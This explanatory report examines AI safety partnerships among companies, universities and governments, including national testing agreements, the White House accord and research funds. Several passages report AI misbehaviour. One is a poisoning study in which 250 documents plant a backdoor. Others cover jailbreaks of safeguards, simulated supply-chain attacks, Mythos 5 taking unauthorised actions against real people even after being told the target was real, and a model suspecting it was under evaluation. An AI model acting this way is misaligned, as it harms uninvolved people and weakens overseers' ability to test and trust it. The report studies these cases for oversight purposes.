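# Partnerships between universities, AI companies and governments on AI safety, and whether they make AI projects more credible

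## What a partnership is and what credibility means

AI companies, universities and government bodies increasingly work together on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A partnership is an arrangement in which at least two of these three sectors share work, money, data or access to a model. Non-profit groups may also take part. Some partnerships test one company's product, and others study a problem common to all AI models. Partners often say their cooperation builds trust.

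A South Korean example shows how many questions an announcement can leave unanswered. On 18 August 2026, the internet company Kakao announced that two of its small language models had come first in a safety comparison with models of similar size. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*, Kakao used AssurAI, a Korean-language test it had developed with the university KAIST and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, in a science ministry project. Both Kakao models scored 0.70, Google's Gemma models 0.68 and 0.66, and Alibaba's Qwen models 0.58 and 0.62.

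The ministry, standards body and university named in the announcement helped to build the test, though a reader might conclude that they had checked the models. Kakao ran the test on its own platform, used an AI model to grade the answers, and chose the rivals. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the questions were made. KAIST researchers wrote the guidelines and sample questions, a data firm had crowdworkers write most of the rest, and reviewers from other universities looked for faults. Kakao tried the questions on its commercial models and fed the results back into the design. Kim Kyunghoon, the Kakao safety leader who commented on the August scores, co-wrote the paper.

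None of this shows that the test favours Kakao, but a company that helped to shape a test knows what sort of question to expect. Even a slight advantage of that kind could explain Kakao's lead over Gemma, which is only 0.02.

Other facts support the claim. The questions and models are public, so anyone with modest equipment can repeat the comparison. The ministry, South Korea's AI Safety Institute and TTA also tested an earlier Kakao model themselves and, in December 2025, rated it above foreign models of similar scale, according to *Kakao’s Lightweight Language Model ‘Kanana-2’ Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* (Kim, 2026). *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (MLex, 2025) identifies those foreign models as Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, which were both more than a year old by then. The partners' names make the Kanana-2 test more credible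 but add little support for the score itself. A careful reader would probably conclude that Kakao's models handle Korean safety questions about as well as their rivals do, and would treat first place as a claim that nobody outside the company has confirmed.

Partnerships that study a general problem raise less suspicion of this sort. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports joint work by Davies and Gal's Oxford research group, the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. The team found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a "backdoor", a hidden weakness that an attacker can later exploit. The same number worked on a model with 600 million parameters and on one with 13 billion,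 which had learned from over 20 times as much data. The result doesn't make anyone's product look better, so Anthropic had less to gain from distorting it, though a company may still benefit from being associated with such partners.

### What each sector controls

Companies have the models, the computing power to run and train them, and the records of how people use them. Industry produced 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to a count cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026). The paper also reports that in 2021 the US government gave 1.5 billion dollars to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on its subsidiary DeepMind alone.

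Universities can offer a degree of independence. Tenure and academic freedom protect researchers who report unwelcome findings. Ethics boards review research on people, and academics expect one another to publish their methods and submit to peer review. Chesterman and Loy argue that these shared practices make academic claims trustworthy, more than any individual's expertise does. They also see these practices weakening in AI, because academics find it hard to verify claims about closed systems they can't inspect.

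Governments have the force of law and classified knowledge about weapons and hostile hackers. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), OpenAI credits its government partners with expertise in machine learning, national security and metrology, the science of measurement. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI and the British AISI were both called the "AI Safety Institute" until 2025. Both work largely through agreements under which companies give them access to models for testing.

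Access matters because outsiders can rarely check a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, unless its maker agrees. The model usually stays on the company's computers, and customers can only send it inputs and read its answers. They can't examine its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data, or switch off its safeguards to see what it would do without them. Before release, they can't use it at all.

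Even a government institute depends on this consent. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic had not confirmed a reason when ITPro published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI, by contrast, had just let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. By August, South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 models, none before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that the country had no legal channel to receive models early.

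Governments can put pressure on AI companies in ways that universities can't. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it. ITPro reports that the US also put temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026. A government that can delay or restrict a release is in a strong position to ask for access, but it still needs people who know what to look for.

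Models with public weights, such as Kakao's, are a partial exception because anyone can test their behaviour. Their makers may still withhold the training data or evaluation methods, a practice that Chesterman and Loy call "open-washing".

### Credibility and reliability

Credibility is how much a given audience believes a project's claims, while reliability is how much those claims deserve to be believed. Suppose 100 safety claims come from projects with the same kind of partner, and 70 turn out to be true. That share measures the claims' reliability, and the average probability that readers assign to them measures their credibility. If readers think each claim is 90% likely to be true, they believe too much. If they think each is 40% likely, they are ignoring good information.

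Suppose a company's engineers carefully test a model and find that it refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100. The finding is reliable, but few people believe it because the company would say so even if it were false. Now suppose the company has researchers from a famous university test a version with extra safeguards, then announces their good results as though they applied to the version on sale. Readers believe this claim even though it is wrong about the product they use.

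People's view of a study's credibility can change even when the study stays the same. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) summarises earlier experiments in which people who were told that industry had funded a piece of research rated its quality lower than people who weren't told. They may have had good reason, because readers who can't check a study have to rely on clues, and the source of the money could be a useful one. Whether it is depends on how often funding distorts results, which readers' ratings don't measure.

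Backing is a partner's publicly stated involvement or approval, as an outside observer sees it. The definition covers both because observers easily mistake involvement for approval. AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, for example, was involvement but not approval. In simulated tests with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other programs depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The phrase "tested by AISI" would be accurate whatever the results were.

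Testing is also not the same as verification. When AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

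In both cases AISI carried out an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Companies run most evaluations themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its sister model Fable 5.1 reports that most of their evaluations were run in-house, and that outside evaluators contributed to the judgment of risk and the decision to launch. An audit is an outside check of a company's practices and claims against a stated standard. An evaluator might test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, while an auditor might check whether the company ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results.

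Anyone who pays for or takes part in such work may have a conflict of interest. The US Institute of Medicine, as quoted by Besley and colleagues, defined conflicts of interest as "circumstances that create a risk" that a secondary interest will improperly influence professionals' judgments or actions concerning a primary interest. Primary interests include the integrity of research and the protection of patients, while secondary interests include money, career and friendship. The definition doesn't require misconduct, so Kakao has a conflict of interest when it grades its own models, even if it grades them perfectly. So does a university department that hopes for another grant from its company partner.

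Governments can have conflicts of interest too, for instance when a ministry that funds a test also wants the national AI industry to do well. Over time, a conflict may lead to capture, in which a body meant to check an industry comes to serve that industry's interests.

### Whose belief, and about what

Credibility depends on the audience, and four audiences matter most for AI safety. Members of the public seldom read technical reports, so they have to judge from a headline and a few names. Researchers can read the methods and, when the material is open, repeat the test. Officials must decide whether to permit, restrict or buy a system, and they may see confidential results. Customers and investors have money at stake. OpenAI lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the results of its work with CAISI and AISI, which is a claim about customers. The same partner may reassure one audience and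 put off another. For example, a national security agency's involvement could impress a bank but alarm a civil liberties campaigner.

The debate about partnerships concerns whether a partner's backing makes people believe a project more and whether it makes the project's findings more reliable. The worst outcome would be for backing to increase belief without improving reliability, because people would then be trusting a label. If backing made the findings more reliable but didn't make people believe them more, people would ignore good work. Researchers have done few direct experiments on partnerships in AI safety, so much of the evidence on both questions comes from food, medicine and pollution auditing. It is uncertain how well this evidence applies to AI.

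### What each kind of study can show

In a vignette experiment, people rate short descriptions whose details the researchers vary at random. Besley and colleagues told 526 Americans about a planned study of trans fats in food. The descriptions differed only in who would do the research: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a US government health agency, a non-profit group of scientists, or some mixture of them. The four partners make 15 combinations, counting each one alone. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, any differences in average ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the partners named.

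Participants rated two things close to credibility. Perceived fairness is how far people expect a research group to hear different views and limit its own bias; the questions included whether the partners would hide important findings. Perceived legitimacy is how willing people are to use a study's results in their own or public decisions. Besley and colleagues do not claim that adding partners reduces bias, and a vignette experiment could not show that it does. Participants also judged a paragraph, without the news coverage and existing loyalties that can influence opinions of a real company.

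In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that differ at random in several features at once. One imaginary AI project might have a university partner, company funding and published results, and the other a government partner, public funding and secret results. After thousands of such choices, the researcher can work out how much each feature raises the chance that people pick a project, and whether, for example, publication matters more to them than who the partner is. However, the choices have no consequences for the participants, who may choose differently when they do.

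Surveys record what people say they think. With a well-drawn sample, they can show how many adults in a country trust universities more than companies to test AI, but they are weaker evidence of causes. One survey that Besley and colleagues build on found that people at US drug regulators' advisory meetings who thought the process was fair were also more willing to accept its outcome. Perhaps the fairness persuaded them to accept the outcome, or perhaps they liked the outcome and so thought well of the process. What people say can also differ from what they do. People tell researchers that they worry about financial conflicts of interest in medicine, yet such conflicts do not seem to make patients much less likely to enrol in a trial.

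Field experiments use random assignment in real settings. A regulator might let some factories choose and pay their own inspectors, assign inspectors to others at random, and then measure the pollution again to see whose reports were accurate. Researchers can use this design to test reliability because the second measurement gives them something to compare the reports with. Such experiments are expensive and need the cooperation of whoever is in charge, and findings about factory inspections may not apply to language models.

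A case report follows one partnership closely. The GPT-5.5 episode shows that a capable government institute can find a serious flaw and then be unable to confirm the fix, but it doesn't show how often this happens or what OpenAI would have done without the institute. The cases that reach the press also overrepresent quarrels, failures and companies' own success stories.

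## Testing agreements between governments and AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, each in a memorandum of understanding with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would have access to major new models before and after their release, work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

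On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All five companies take part voluntarily. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI gave no breakdown of that figure, so it doesn't show how often the testers found a serious fault or persuaded a company to fix one.

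In the autumn of 2026 the US government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

### How a test runs

A test starts when the company gives government staff access to a model. CAISI's announcements set no minimum time between that access and the model's release, so a company could leave the testers little time.

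Companies frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, and an attacker who bypassed the safeguards could use that ability.

CAISI and AISI tested models this way in July 2026, when they compared American models with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards and had each model try to break into a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Customers normally use the American models with the safeguards on, so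 the scores measure ability and are weak evidence of how safe the products on sale are. The simulated network also had no defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one.

Officials from other agencies can take part by giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Staff there who have secret knowledge of weapons can check whether the instructions a model gives would work, which few university laboratories could do.

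It is less clear who chooses the tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's mandate as leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and bad advice to a distressed user are not on that list, so a model could pass all of CAISI's tests and still cause harms that many people care about.

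Companies help build the testing methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's work with CAISI and NIST to develop frameworks, datasets and workflows for safety testing. Microsoft's position is somewhat like Kakao's, though knowing how a test works is less of an advantage than knowing the questions.

CAISI also works with Scale AI, a company that makes tests for AI models. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or dangerous purposes, and reported results for about 30 frontier models. Models typically got about half the questions right and the best got about two thirds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models mostly answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale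 keeps the questions private so that companies can't train their models on them. This makes the scores more reliable but prevents outsiders from checking for badly written questions.

A testing body can still publish its methods while keeping its questions secret. On 24 November 2026, CAISI asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know (announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

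Taxpayers fund CAISI, but its budget is much smaller than AISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives CAISI's budget as 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about 15 million dollars, including part of a government loan, and AISI's at almost six times that. Both imply that AISI has between 80 and 90 million dollars.

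Both institutes are publicly funded, so neither loses a paying customer when it reports a fault, as an auditor hired by a company might. Both still need the company's goodwill to see its next model. CAISI's announcements leave out who pays for the computing power, which can be expensive when a large model works on a task for hours.

If the result is bad, CAISI can tell the company, and in its May announcement CAISI referred to "voluntary product improvements". CAISI has announced no terms that require a company to fix a fault, delay a release or warn its customers.

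### Who may publish the results

CAISI has not said in its announcements whether a company can hold back or edit a report on its model. In May 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, removed the part of its website that described the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

The government can stop its own testing centre from publishing. In June 2026 the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In a letter on 26 June, Ted Budd, a senator from Trump's party, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish as far as possible. He argued that open findings help later researchers (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

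NIST lists several publications since June, including guidance on handling incidents and assessments of three Chinese models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3), so the halt is not complete. It seems to apply to reports on American models. In its earlier form, the centre published joint evaluations with AISI of models that were not yet on sale, so it could publish such reports when the government and the companies were willing.

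If CAISI publishes only on Chinese models, readers will get a lopsided picture even if every report is accurate, because they will learn about security holes in Chinese models but not about similar ones in American models. CAISI also has a conflict of interest when it compares American models with foreign ones, because its mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

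### What Executive Order 14409 adds

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a separate route for testing, with security agencies in charge. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They were also to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. The order gives NIST's director only an advisory role and doesn't mention CAISI.

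The order also called for a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

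The 30-day period ends when a model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Officials finished the framework in August and presented it to leading AI companies at the White House. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September.

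Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are to submit models close to their final form, which would help avoid the trouble AISI had checking the final version of GPT-5.5. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the company's employees may have limited access to it. Models with public weights seem to fall outside the framework, and some of their makers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

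Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its test tasks, they would soon turn up in training data, and if the threshold were public, developers would know what score to stay under. Secrecy is harder to defend about which kinds of model the framework covers, how a firm becomes a trusted partner, or what officials do when a model worries them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that Nolan quotes, objects that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

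*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, makes the more technical criticism that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then judges which models meet it, while nobody outside has the means to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. Security officials would keep the final decision.

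The proposal would bring university centres into a testing process that now involves only AI companies and the government. The centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they already work under contract for the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

### The British agreements

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it gets access to models through voluntary agreements. It has tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, and in December 2025 the two signed a memorandum that extended their work from testing to research. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) say Google DeepMind will share its models, data and ideas, and promise joint publications.

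The research topics are how to monitor a model's "chain of thought" (the text in which it works through a problem before it answers), how chatbots affect people's wellbeing, and how AI may change the labour market. A memorandum like this makes AISI a collaborator of a company whose models it also tests. Collaboration gives AISI's staff a better understanding of the models, but may make them more reluctant to embarrass the company.

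Microsoft's agreement with AISI, announced in May 2026, covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. AISI's announcement, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, is a few sentences long. It gives no terms for access, payment or publication and refers readers to Microsoft's announcement.

AISI publishes findings on American companies' models. On 2 December 2026 it published results from pre-release testing, including a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour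 elsewhere.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This is awkward for AISI as well as for Anthropic, because it casts doubt on the kind of test AISI runs.

AISI has also reported on its own failures. In July 2026, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, as Nolan reports, so its own set-up contributed to the incident.

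AISI then reran part of the episode to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved that way. Its researchers gave the model a summary of its earlier actions, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic did its own analysis and said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

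A company's agreement with AISI evidently doesn't prevent AISI from publishing unfavourable reports. These examples can't show whether AISI has left out other findings, because nobody outside knows what it found but didn't publish.

National institutes also compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI reported that the network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue their work on best practice. In joint exercises, institutes in several countries have given models the same tasks in different languages to see how much test conditions affect the results. If several institutes get the same result, one government's preferences are less likely to explain it.

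### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has agreements with both CAISI and AISI, did not sign. Under the accord, the companies arrange their own checks.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

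The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies again. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Their commitment on the board committee is weaker. The White House said they "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

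Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work itself. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and hold its board review a month later with little or nothing from the auditor to discuss.

Another difficulty is that the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards to be audited against, and they write those standards themselves. An auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its own undemanding standards. The accord says that the companies will meet to agree on common standards, and that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. The government has not explained how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press.

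### Testing bodies and regulators

CAISI and AISI test models and give advice. Unlike a regulator, they cannot demand information, order a company to change or withdraw a product, or punish it if it refuses. Transformer notes that neither federal officials nor the AI companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI.

Other parts of the US government do have such power, as the Commerce Department's export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models showed. Transformer's account suggests that testing had little to do with that decision. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a technical briefing, but the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that contradictory policies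 and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. If the public shares that view, the administration's approval may add little to a company's credibility.

CAISI is also easy to sideline because it has no permanent basis in law. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. Two former officials told Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could soften or suppress its findings, while others hope that the connection will bring it money and influence. The AP report gives no example of an altered finding.

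AISI also lacks the power to punish, but it appears to have more influence. Transformer notes that it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may reflect AISI's larger staff and budget, or the companies may not have credited CAISI for work it did in secret.

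In the summer of 2026, members of Congress were discussing ways to strengthen CAISI. One bill would establish it in law and give it up to $20 million a year. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have it license independent auditors and require frontier companies to use one, though the companies could ignore the auditor's advice.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already places special, legally binding duties on companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The companies must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify whether the company's own staff or outsiders must do the evaluating.

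A code of practice published in July 2025 goes further on that point. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements another way.

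The European system differs from the American and British ones mainly in its powers over companies that refuse testing. The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and it can fine the maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. AISI had no comparable powers when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it.

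But legal power doesn't guarantee a good test. The AI Office needs skilled staff to use its access, and under the code the company still picks the outside evaluator. A voluntary institute with strong researchers may find more faults than a regulator without them, but it can't require companies to fix those faults.

### The claim that testing builds trust

Companies often present government testing as a way to win public trust. When Microsoft announced its agreements with CAISI and AISI, Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, called continual, careful testing "essential to building trust and confidence", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The signatories of the White House accord said every company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,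 wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

None of these statements included evidence about what the public believes. Microsoft cited no survey or experiment in which people trusted a model more after learning that a government had tested it. It argued that good tests show whether a system works as intended and that governments have national security expertise that companies lack. Those are reasons to expect more reliable findings, but they don't show that the public will hear about the findings, understand them or believe them.

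Microsoft compared its work with CAISI to stress tests of airbags, seatbelts and brakes. But in the US, a government agency crashes the cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards that manufacturers have to meet. Someone choosing between American AI models can't look up how each one did in CAISI's tests, as a car buyer can with crash tests. Microsoft has promised to share what it learns from the partnerships as they progress, but it gave no dates and did not commit to publishing results that reflect badly on its own models.

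## Joint research by universities and AI companies

When a university and an AI company do research together, their contract specifies who chooses the question, who owns the data, who can delay or stop publication, and what the partners must disclose. These terms largely determine whether outsiders will ever see an unfavourable result. They differ considerably between a grant from one company, a fund that several companies pay into, and a programme led by a government.

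### Grants, shared staff and private data

The simplest arrangement is a grant from a single company. For example, the AI company Thinking Machines invites outside researchers to propose safety projects, then gives the winners access to its models for up to six months, with regular check-ins. According to its *Safety Research Grants*, the company judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, whether a proposed test measures what it is meant to measure, and how easily others could reproduce the method. Fellowships are similar, but the money supports a person rather than a project.

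Researchers propose the questions, but the company chooses which researchers to work with, so it can reject an unwelcome project without outsiders finding out. The company also controls access to its model. A researcher who needs that access until the paper is finished, or who hopes for a second grant, has a reason to soften any criticism of the company, even if the terms allow free publication.

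Some academics also hold a post at an AI company. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. He is also one of seven expert advisers to the Alignment Project, a British research fund to which OpenAI contributes. OpenAI announced his board appointment, but the Alignment Project's website lists only his university post. It lists another adviser, Sydney Levine, as a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. When someone has two employers, who owns a result and who may publish it can depend on which employer they were working for at the time. Readers can seldom tell this from a paper, and a paper that names only the university will look more independent than it is.

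Companies also let universities use private data under contract. In spring 2024, a university team set out to build an AI negotiator that would learn to bargain from millions of real negotiations on an online marketplace. Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, report that lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts over several months before the research could begin, disagreeing mainly about what the academics could publish and what had to stay private. The paper doesn't name the marketplace, though Mekel-Bobrov works at eBay and Bergemann and Ghili are at Yale.

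In that project the academics chose the question, and the company kept the data and every model trained on it. The company could delay a paper for a limited time but had little power to stop its publication. The authors have published a template based on the contract, so readers can examine the kind of terms that applied.

### The AI Safety Fund

Researchers depend less on any one company when several companies fund them jointly. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The four companies founded the Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of frontier models.

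For its first grants, in 2024, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers itself. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that the fund paid only for research on models that companies had already released, and that it promised to make the results public. The grants therefore did not cover research on models before release, when a company can still change its plans easily.

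The AI Safety Fund opened its second round to competition in late 2024. It offered up to $500,000 for projects on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and up to $600,000 for projects on biosecurity. It asked applicants working on agents to plan how other scientists would check their findings. In the biosecurity call, the fund described itself as independent of its funders and said applicants critical of them could still receive grants.

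The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 grantees chosen from more than 100 proposals. They shared over $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each. Four are universities: Caltech, Morgan State, Toronto and Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The others are companies and non-profit groups. Morgan State's project compares how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The announcement gives each grantee's name and project title but not the size of each grant, and it describes the selection as "a rigorous review process".

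A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, was running the fund when it promised independence. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and since then the fund has been managed directly by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, although the money is meant for independent research on those companies' models. The fund may still keep its promise, but an applicant who has criticised OpenAI has to trust a body that OpenAI helped to found.

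Researchers shouldn't publish some discoveries, such as instructions for a new way to attack hospitals. The AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity funding call required a plan for handling security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones. But a funder could also cite security to hold back a finding that was merely embarrassing, so it matters who decides what to publish.

### The Alignment Project

AI companies can fund researchers through a government body rather than directly. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The fund started with £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it, along with foundations, investors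 and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the British government said the winners came from eight countries and linked the fund to "trust and public confidence in AI".

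Researchers proposed their own projects within AISI's published research priorities. The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* lists five tests: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. An AISI researcher, called a sponsor, then helped each shortlisted team improve its plan over several weeks. The sponsors did not sit on the final panel because they might have argued for projects they had helped to shape, according to the Alignment Project's *Clarification Questions* (2025). A selection board made the funding decisions.

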